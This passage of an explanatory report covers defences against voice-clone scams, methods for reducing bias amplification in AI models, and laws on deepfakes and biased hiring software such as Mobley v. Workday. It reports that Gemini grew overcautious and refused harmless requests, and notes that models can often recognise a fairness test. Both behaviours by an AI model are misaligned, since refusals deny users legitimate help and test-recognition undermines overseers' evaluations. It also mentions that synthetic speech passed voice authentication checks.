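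These people were the lucky ones, so we can't work out a success rate from their stories. The stories do suggest that the hard part is getting people to check at all. One caller begged a man not to ring his father, and the man was fooled despite having spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. Another caller asked a grandmother to keep the news from his parents. A bank teller told her the call was a scam, but she didn't believe it because she was sure of the voice. A request for secrecy is therefore a better warning sign than the sound of the voice.

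The phone number has to come from a source the caller doesn't control. A bank card or an old statement is safer than a web search. Brookman cites a newspaper report that scammers had easily got Google to display false customer service numbers for well-known companies.

A family code word is useful when a relative can't be reached. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor interviewed by Arshad, recommends agreeing on one that only the two people know. A secret word is better than a question about the family, because scammers often know such details already. It can also still expose a scammer who talks back in a cloned voice, which Joint Economic Committee (2026) warns is now possible in real time. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for the word, or a child may forget it. Code words are sensible advice, but there is less evidence for them than for call-backs, which have exposed fakes in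 some cases.

Companies can require a call-back before any large payment. A second employee looks up the executive's number in the company's own directory and calls to confirm. This employee must not rely on the first one's evidence, because another approver on the Arup video call would have seen the same fake colleagues. This advice too is sensible but untested, though it addresses what went wrong at Arup and in the alleged New York scheme.

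In research cited by Sharma and colleagues, synthetic speech got past the voice checks of WeChat and Amazon's Alexa, which is evidence against banks using a voice as a password. A bank can instead ask for approval in its app or for a physical security key, as long as it offers an alternative to customers who can't use them. This stops a scammer from getting into an account with a cloned voice, but not from talking a customer into making a payment. The approval screen should therefore state the amount and the recipient, so that a customer who thinks they are "cancelling a fraud" can see that they are sending money.

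| Safeguard | What it stops | What it cannot stop | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent tick box | Very little | Anyone willing to lie | Good evidence that it fails |
| Spoken consent statement | Casual cloning from online audio | Clones made elsewhere, open models | One small test with mixed results |
| Block on named people | Clones of listed public figures | Clones of everyone else | Mostly companies' own accounts |
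| Preset voices with an output check | Copying within one product | Copying with other products | Good results in OpenAI's own test |
| Likeness controls | New videos of people who refuse permission | Copies already downloaded | Mixed, with a public failure at Sora's launch |
| Watermark | Marked AI content passing as real | Unmarked fakes, badly damaged files | Sound in principle, weak in public tools |
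| Signed provenance record | Undetected changes to a signed file | Removal of the record, staged scenes | Sound in principle, often lost or ignored |
| Platform label | Some honest confusion | Unlabelled fakes, harm from known fakes | Several audits with poor results; small labels failed in a Canadian study |
| Detector | Some fakes without marks | New kinds of fake, floods of false alarms | Many tests, poor outside the laboratory |
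| Call-back on a known number | Fakes of any quality | Fraud on people too frightened to check | Strong logic and individual cases |
| Family code word | Callers who don't know the word | Forgetting or revealing it | Sensible advice |
| Second approval for payments | Fraud that fools one employee | Fraud that fools both | Sensible advice that fits known cases |
| Replacing voice passwords | Clones opening accounts | Customers tricked into paying | Experiments show that synthetic speech can pass voice checks |

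## What reduces bias amplification?

In image-recognition models, the best-tested remedy cuts bias amplification by half to two thirds, with little loss of accuracy. Balancing the training data, the more obvious remedy, did not reduce amplification in the same tests. Text and image generators are harder to correct because reducing one bias can worsen another, and a correction that ignores context can produce absurd results.

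Removing amplification is a smaller goal than removing bias. Women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures but 10% of the engineers in the images it generated. Raising that 10% to 25% would remove all of the amplification relative to the training data, but three quarters of the generated engineers would still be men. Going further requires choosing and justifying another target, such as equal shares.

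### Balancing the data

Wang and colleagues, who proposed measuring amplification by "leakage", also tested whether balanced data prevents amplification. They discarded photographs until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. In COCO, which is labelled by object, this removed 73% of the photographs, but amplification stayed at about 10 points. In imSitu, which is labelled by activity, amplification rose from 20.5 points to 21.6.

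Balancing also made the models less accurate, because they had fewer pictures to learn from. A designer could avoid this loss of accuracy by collecting more pictures of the rarer combinations instead of discarding the common ones. But the amplification would probably remain, because designers can't balance a dataset for things nobody has labelled, such as the children in many kitchen scenes.

Developers can also write examples that the training data lacks. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) used a language model to rewrite short sentences about people at work, switching the person's sex. Adding these sentences to the training data narrowed a classifier's performance gap between the sexes from 7.2% to 1.9% and raised its accuracy from 96.7% to 99.1%. Simply swapping the pronouns narrowed the gap further, to 0.7%, but lowered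 accuracy to 95.6%. This is weak evidence because the dataset was small and artificial, and the study measured a performance gap rather than bias amplification. A language model that writes training data can also add its own biases.

### Training a model to ignore sex

Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. While the main model learns to recognise objects, a second model, the critic, learns to guess the person's sex from the main model's internal representation of the picture. The main model's training then rewards it for recognising objects and for making the critic fail. Training minimises

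task error − λ × critic's error

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. The table compares this method with others on COCO. The F1 score combines how many of the objects a model finds with how many of its answers are right, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Amplification (points) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| Blacking out faces | 9.3 | 51.8 |
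| Blacking out the whole area around each person | 5.3 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial training | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial training on balanced data | 2.5 | 39.0 |

Adversarial training more than halved amplification and lowered accuracy by little more than one point. On imSitu, it cut amplification from 20.5 points to 6.6 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Hiding faces barely reduced amplification, presumably because clothes, posture and surroundings also reveal a person's sex. Hiding everything around the person reduced it more but removed many of the objects that the model was supposed to find.

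In the COCO results, some bias would have remained even without amplification. An attacker model could correctly guess people's sex from the main model's output 70% of the time before the remedy and 65% afterwards. The figure would have been 60% without amplification, because the true labels give some information about sex, and 50% without any bias.

Chatbot designers also use preference tuning, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) warns that the model also inherits the raters' biases. In hiring audits, newer models showed less bias against Black applicants than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the audits compared finished models, so they can't show whether preference tuning reduced the bias.

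### Holding predictions to the training proportions

A designer can also leave the model alone and correct its answers. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the 2017 amplification metric, did this for models that predict both an activity and the sex of the person doing it. Their rule is that, across a whole batch of pictures, men's share of each activity must stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data, *b*:

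*b* − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ *b* + 0.05

Checking every possible set of labels for thousands of pictures would take too long, so they approach the answer in rounds:

1. Give each picture its highest-scoring label.
2. Calculate men's share of each activity across the batch.
3. Where a share is out of range, slightly lower the scores for the over-represented sex in that activity.
4. Repeat until every share is in range, or for at most 100 rounds.

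The adjustment is the same for every picture of an activity, so it changes only the labels where the model's two best answers had nearly equal scores. This helps explain why the method reduces accuracy so little. On new photographs, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 in imSitu (40.5%) and from 0.040 to 0.021 in COCO (47.5%). Accuracy fell by 0.13 percentage points or less in both.

Many activities never reached the permitted range. In the cooking example, men were 33% of the cooks in the training data and 16% in the original predictions, and the correction raised their share only to 20%. The method also needs a large batch of pictures, and it assumes that the new pictures have the same mix of people as the training data. If more men have taken up cooking since, the constraint will change correct answers to fit the old proportions.

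How well the constraint works also depends on the metric. When Wang and colleagues tested it on COCO with their leakage measure, amplification rose from 12.9 to 13.2 points, while adversarial training reduced it to 4.8. Matching the overall counts evidently did not stop the model's outputs from revealing people's sex. Even on the 2017 metric, there may be an easier fix for COCO, since Wang and Russakovsky nearly eliminated the amplification by adjusting their model's cut-off for "man".

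The constraint is designed to remove amplification, so even if it worked perfectly, women would still be two thirds of the cooks. A designer could set *b* to 50%, but in a recognition system that would mean labelling some women as men. In an image generator, an equal split wouldn't misidentify anyone, because the people in the pictures are invented.

### Settings and prompts

The easiest ways to reduce a generator's bias change how people use it. *How I Met Your Bias* reports that lower guidance and fewer noise-removing steps can push an image model's bias below that of its training data. In tests with coloured digits, adding fresh random noise during generation strengthened the bias, but only during a middle stretch of the process, when the researchers think the model determines the biased feature. A designer could reduce the noise at that stage without retraining the model. But in the lawyer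 test, Stable Diffusion drew almost only men even at the best number of steps.

Users can ask for balance in the prompt. Dimgba and colleagues had three language models write 24 short stories about workers in each of 25 occupational groups. They then asked for an "equal and balanced" mix. In a third version, they also showed each model its own explanation of why its earlier stories had been unbalanced. The table gives the share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

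| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Request with the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Adding the explanation helped Claude but left the other two models further from balance than the simple request did. For combinations of sex and ethnicity, though, all three models moved significantly closer to equal shares. But the version with explanations also asked for balance "within each ethnicity", which the simple request did not. That phrase might account for the gain, so the study doesn't establish that explanations help.

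In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tested prompts that ask for worked reasoning. They had GPT-4o write short programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone is a credit risk. They counted a program as biased if changing only a protected attribute changed the decision for more than a tenth of the people in a dataset. The table shows the share of biased programs.

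| Data and attribute | No remedy | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records, sex | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Census records, sex | 78% | 5% | 0% |
| Census records, age | 99% | 89% | 6% |
| Criminal records, age | 82% | 82% | 7% |

Reasoning alone greatly reduced the use of sex as a factor but hardly affected the use of age, perhaps because age is legitimate to consider in some decisions and not in others. Small changes to a prompt could also increase bias. When the researchers had the model first list the attributes it would need, the share of credit programs biased by sex fell to 1%, but the share of criminal-record programs biased by race rose from 7% to 80%.

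Telling the model which attribute was protected brought every score to zero. This shows only that the programs stopped using that attribute. A program that ignores sex can still disadvantage women by using something correlated with it, such as type of job, and this test would not detect that. American hospital software disadvantaged Black patients in a similar way, by ranking people on predicted costs.

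### Filtering a batch

Someone who generates many pictures can also discard some to restore the intended proportions. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal logic for deciding when to do this. The logic can express whether a batch is within its limits so far, how likely it is to stay within them, and how many pictures to remove if it doesn't.

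In one example, a user wants six pictures of engineers, half of them women, and has pictures of two men and two women so far. The last two pictures could come out in four ways, two of which give an even split, so the chance under the logic is one half. This assumes all four are equally likely. If the generator draws men 75% of the time, the chance is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%.

Filtering is wasteful when the generator is far from the target. If women's share of the output is *p* and the target is a larger share *t*, the most that a user can keep is

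share kept = *p* / *t*

If 10% of the pictures show women, as with Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers, a user can keep 40% of them and match the training data's 25%, or keep 20% and reach equal shares. To end up with the same number of pictures, the user must therefore generate twice as many to remove the bias as to remove only the amplification. Filtering can't help someone who wants a single picture, and it doesn't change how women look in the pictures that remain. Buda and colleagues illustrate their logic only with toy examples, so its effect on a real generator is unknown.

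### Fixing one bias can worsen others

Most tests of a remedy measure only the bias it is meant to reduce. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) also checked for side effects on other biases. The study applied four techniques to ten language models, targeting one type of bias at a time: gender, race, religion or profession. Measuring the three other types after each of the 160 interventions gave 480 checks for side effects.

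Two of the techniques remove a "bias direction" from the lists of numbers inside a model. For gender, the researchers fed in pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and calculated the main direction, *v*, in which the resulting lists differed. They then subtracted that direction from each list *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Another technique edits a small part of the model's weights, and the last adds an instruction to the prompt.

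Only 20.6% of the interventions significantly improved the score for the targeted bias. In 31.5% of the checks for side effects, the score for another bias became significantly worse. For instance, interventions against racial bias lowered the score for profession bias by an average of 3.2 points out of 100.

These figures are often easy to misread, because the score mixes bias with basic competence. If *C* is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, then

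score = *C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

A model with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a remedy reduces *S* to 55 but also lowers *C* to 75, the score drops to 67.5, even though the model is less biased. The 31.5% therefore includes cases in which the model became less coherent rather than more biased. When only stereotyping was counted, editing the weights reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of attempts, and the other techniques did so in 35% to 45%.

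The models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so larger commercial models might lose less. The religion test had only 78 examples, so chance could have affected its results considerably. Still, the study gives designers a strong reason to measure more than the bias they set out to fix. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on image generators, finds no standard test for doing so. It recommends checking the reduction in bias along with picture quality, faithfulness to the prompt, performance on unfamiliar concepts and side effects.

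### Gemini's missing context

A correction for bias can cause new problems when a designer applies it everywhere, as Google did with Gemini. Google had tuned the chatbot to show a range of people before letting it generate pictures of people in February 2024. The results caused an outcry, and included Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature.

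A day later Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The tuning did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, and the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google's original aim was reasonable for a prompt such as "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's race open. A correction has to distinguish such prompts from ones that do not leave it open, such as a prompt about a particular historical army.

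Google later restored pictures of people with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered. Lack of variety remained a problem. In the January 2026 tests for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a different, later Google model generated almost only women for prompts such as "a person", and software classified none of them as Black. Raghavan had said people would want variety from open-ended prompts like these.

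### Developers' tests and outside audits

Some developers publish bias tests in a model's system card, which describes how they evaluated the model. A system card from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether six models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality.

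These tests are useful for catching a model that gets worse from one version to the next. But they compare a model with an ideal of equal treatment, so they measure bias rather than amplification. A good score on short questions is also weak evidence of how the model will rank real job applicants, especially since models can often recognise a fairness test.

Outside auditors can test what a company overlooks or would prefer not to publish. The best-known evidence that such audits change products is that the companies named in *Gender Shades* later reduced their error gaps. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, though the companies might have improved their software anyway. Outside pressure can also work quickly, as in the Gemini episode, when public complaints got a feature withdrawn within weeks.

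There is much less evidence that audits improve what happens to applicants, borrowers or patients. Researchers would need to compare outcomes before and after an audit, ideally also against outcomes at similar organisations that had not been audited. An audit that reports only overall figures, as the published analysis of pymetrics' hiring models did, can give false reassurance.

### After release

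Bias can change after release even if the model doesn't. The Jobindex system's suggestions became fairer to women without retraining, probably because the pool of candidates had changed. A different change could have made them less fair. A deployer therefore needs to keep measuring bias and to compare the results with a fixed baseline rather than with the previous version's output, which may already have drifted.

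Small deployers can't do this alone. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap *d* in selection rates is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the typical selection rate. If a system selects about half of all applicants, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes about 1,600 people in each group. An employer with 200 applicants a year would wait a very long time, but a vendor that pools results from many employers could find the gap quickly.

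Letting people contest decisions can help those whom a system has already treated unfairly, if the reviewer has not absorbed the system's bias. It is a poor way to discover amplification, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result. Complaints can still help investigators work out where to look if the deployer records them by group and passes them to the designer, who can then test whether the same fault affects other people.

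## What does the law require?

In the European Union, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, mark AI-generated media and label deepfakes. American federal law is narrower. It requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes on request and restricts cloned voices in automated calls, but it gives people no general right to stop others from copying their voice or likeness. Ordinary discrimination law covers bias in AI systems in both the EU and the United States, but applicants find it hard to use. The leading American case, against the hiring software company Workday, is nearly four years old, and no court has decided whether the software is biased.

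Lawmakers have focused most on fake content. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 new laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information in 2025, compared with 11 in 2016. Older measures tended to ban "false information" generally, while newer ones more often target a specific harm, such as deepfakes or intimate images. The count leaves out American states and covers much more than impersonation, so it is better evidence of the direction of lawmaking than of how many laws protect people from impersonation.

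### Chatbots, marks and labels in the EU

The EU's main rules on impersonation are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The article has three duties that matter here:

- The designer of a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent must make sure that it tells people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The designer of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
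- The deployer must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 on these duties, a notice in the small print doesn't count as telling people. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, so one that phones a restaurant for a customer has to say that it is an AI and that it is calling for that customer.

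The marking duty applies to narrow tools such as voice cloners as well as large general models. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that designers must mark. The guidelines exempt customised voices for people who speak through a device, as long as the software doesn't change the meaning. Someone who has lost their speech to ALS can therefore use an unmarked clone of their own voice.

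Article 50 doesn't specify how to mark a file, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, does. Around 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories agree to put two marks on most media, a signed provenance record and a watermark. They must also offer a detector for their own marks, normally free of charge. Text of less than about 150 words, which includes many scam messages, needs no watermark because current methods don't work on anything so short.

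The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until they do, a journalist with a suspicious video would have to try each company's detector in turn.

Under the guidelines, a video needs a deepfake label if it shows something plausibly real and could pass as authentic, whether or not its maker meant to deceive. Satire and art need only a lighter label that doesn't spoil the work, but the label can't appear only in the end credits. The Flemish socialist party's video, in which a fake Donald Trump said only at the end that the video was fake, would probably not meet that requirement today.

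The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who clones a neighbour's voice out of spite therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label the recording, though he may be breaking other laws. The file should still contain the designer's mark, unless he used a tool that doesn't add one.

Labels don't undo the harm of sexual deepfakes, and the EU has now banned AI systems that make them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table shows when the main European duties start.

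| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure, labels on deepfakes and public-interest text, marking by new generators |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generators already on the market before August, ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 February 2027 | Shared watermark detection for companies that signed the Code |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit |

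### Removal requests and robocalls in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, and the Act doesn't let victims sue a platform that ignores their requests.

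The Act covers only intimate images, which it defines as showing nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis would fall outside it. It also does not protect someone like the Baltimore principal, who was impersonated in a fake recording with no sexual content.

An FTC rule in force since April 2024 bans people from falsely posing as a business or a government body, whatever technology they use. It lets the FTC seek refunds for victims and civil penalties. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a sheriff's officer breaks the rule, but the rule as adopted does not cover one who poses as somebody's daughter. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of private individuals. Ordinary fraud law already covers the scammer posing as a daughter, so the rule mainly affects who can bring a case and what they can recover.

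In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. The law generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent first. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately. The right to sue belongs to the recipient, so it wouldn't help the person whose voice the caller copied.

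### The NO FAKES Act

American federal law has no general remedy for people whose voice or face someone has copied. State laws offer some protection, but it depends on where people live. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, has protected voices against unauthorised AI copies since July 2024.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right, which Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes as protecting the voice and likeness of all Americans from unauthorised AI copies. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026.

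It then stalled on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on 30 September when Marsha Blackburn, one of its co-sponsors, tried to move it forward. One senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so this was not a vote by the full Senate. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

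The main objection is that the bill would suppress lawful speech. A platform that leaves up an unauthorised replica could owe damages, while one that wrongly deletes a parody would usually owe nothing, so a cautious platform would delete both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument against the 2025 version. Supporters point out that the 2025 version had exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. Blackburn says AI should not give scammers "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness without permission".

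The exceptions answer only part of the objection. They would protect a satirist who went to court, but a platform with thousands of removal requests may not check which videos are satire. A quick way to restore wrongly removed videos would probably protect more speech than a longer list of exceptions. Still, because the objection is about how platforms would handle requests, it is a weak reason to deny people any claim against someone who sells a copy of their voice.

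### Denmark's likeness right and China's labels

Denmark's government chose copyright law for a similar purpose. Under the bill it published in 2025, people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or movements that others had shared without consent, and could seek compensation. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would apply even if the imitation fooled nobody, which fits the philosophers' view that consent matters as well as honesty. But it would cover only imitations that are shared, so it would not apply to the secret sexual deepfake in Kirkpatrick's example.

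China relies more on labels. Since September 2025, Chinese AI services have had to add a visible or audible label to generated media that could mislead people, along with a hidden record in the file. Unlike Article 50, the Chinese rules also require platforms to check uploads for that record. If platforms find it, they label the post as AI-generated. If they don't, but the user says the post is AI-generated, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they have neither the record nor a statement from the user but detect signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

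Western platforms often failed to read marks in Indicator's tests, so the Chinese rule targets a real weakness. But in a country that censors political speech, a hidden record of where a post came from could help officials find its author. A European version would need to guard against that risk.

Chinese law also lets individuals sue. The Civil Code forbids using technology to forge someone's likeness, and protects voices in a similar way. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after companies made and sold an AI version of her voice without her permission.

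### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law covers unintended bias, although it doesn't mention AI. Under the disparate impact theory, an applicant must first show that a particular hiring practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

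The lawsuit against Workday tests whether this theory applies to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none, and that some rejections came within hours. His résumé could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

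A hundred rejections look suspicious but prove little on their own. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Many applicants face worse odds than that. If someone has a 2% chance with each application, the probability of 100 rejections in a row is

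0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so even a fair system would reject about one such person in eight every time. The speed of the replies suggests automation, but a fast decision can still be a fair one.

The most important ruling so far came in July 2024, from Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Federal law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Lin decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find jobs for people. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had allegedly let it reject applicants, which is traditionally the employer's job. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria by rote.

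Lin had asked the two sides about a vendor that knowingly sells software to screen out every graduate of historically Black colleges. If the law treated that vendor as only a toolmaker, the company most at fault might escape liability. In her ruling, she warned against "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". She also dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, though Mobley can ask to revive it if he finds evidence.

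Hiring software can influence a rejection even when a recruiter makes the final decision. In one experiment on biased hiring advice, people followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. Workday's best defence is that recruiters decide whom to reject. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each one chooses which features to switch on. The defence is stronger when a recruiter reads every application.

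As the table shows, later rulings have mostly let the case continue. They settled what the plaintiffs may try to prove, but did not decide whether the plaintiffs are right.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can be liable as an agent of employers |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join a nationwide age claim |
| March 2026 | Federal age law lets applicants sue over disparate impact |
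| May 2026 | Workday can keep its bias tests private and need not produce its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a disability claim can proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal the March ruling before the case ends |

The May 2025 ruling created a "collective", a group that people must choose to join. It covers applicants rejected since September 2020 (Holland & Knight, 2025). *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. The court examines such a group more closely after both sides have exchanged evidence, and employers then usually ask the court to break the group up (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

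Workday asked the judge to block the class action on 10 November 2026, by which time more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Workday says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on a disputed feature, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the rest. If that is correct, many of these people can't blame the AI for their rejections. The similar outcomes don't rule out bias at the 112 employers, because most applicants are rejected everywhere and bias would appear only as a difference in rejection rates between groups.

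The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Even if the plaintiffs succeed, the age claim could fail on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Lin refused an early appeal on this question because it would not move the case forward (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

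The June 2026 ruling may matter more to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law makes an agent liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable. The law can also protect applicants in other states if the vendor runs its screening from California, as many software companies could. In the disability claim, one plaintiff alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment, which would let it disadvantage ill people without any record of a diagnosis.

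### Laws aimed at hiring software

Some governments have tried to prevent biased decisions instead of waiting for lawsuits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two.

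The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit, so an employer can publish a large disparity and keep using the software, though the figures may help someone sue under other laws. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

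Few employers appear to comply, and the city has done little about it. In a study of 391 employers published in 2024, researchers found only 18 audit reports. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day and cites the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants may not know that a tool rejected them.

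Connecticut has a simpler rule. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers there have been unable to cite AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The rule does not help an applicant prove that a disparity exists.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, then postponed it from February to the end of June 2026. According to HR Dive's account from March, the law requires employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. A duty of care can cover problems that an annual audit misses, but it's vaguer, and a company can dispute what was reasonable. Since the state has already changed the timetable once, employers should check the current text before relying on that description.

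The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but they don't apply yet. It classes AI used in hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Designers of these systems will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start in 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

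The delay gives companies 16 more months to prepare, but during that time employers can use hiring software that nobody has had to test under the Act. However, the Omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes testing easier, because companies can't compare how a system treats racial groups if the law stops them from handling data about race.

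In the meantime, existing European discrimination law forbids indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

### Washington steps back from disparate impact

American federal agencies used to support applicants in cases like Mobley's. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting his argument that the law covers Workday. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority, and called for an end to the use of disparate impact wherever the law allows. The EEOC then moved to close its pending complaints of this kind.

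Supporters of the order argue that the theory pushes employers to balance their numbers by race, which is unfair to individuals. An employer that fears a lawsuit over any disparity may stop using a test that predicts performance well. But under the theory, an employer can keep a test that is related to the job and necessary. Without the theory, a biased hiring system would be lawful as long as nobody meant it to discriminate, and bias amplification seldom involves intent.

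The order doesn't change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and private applicants can still sue under it, as Mobley is doing. But they now have to pay for their cases and gather evidence with little help from the government.

### Who holds the evidence

Someone who claims to have been copied usually has the main evidence. The Baltimore principal, for example, could play the recording and offer his real voice for comparison. Where the law gives people a right to have a copy removed, they can use it without anyone else's data. They don't need to know who made the copy either, because the platform can act on the request.

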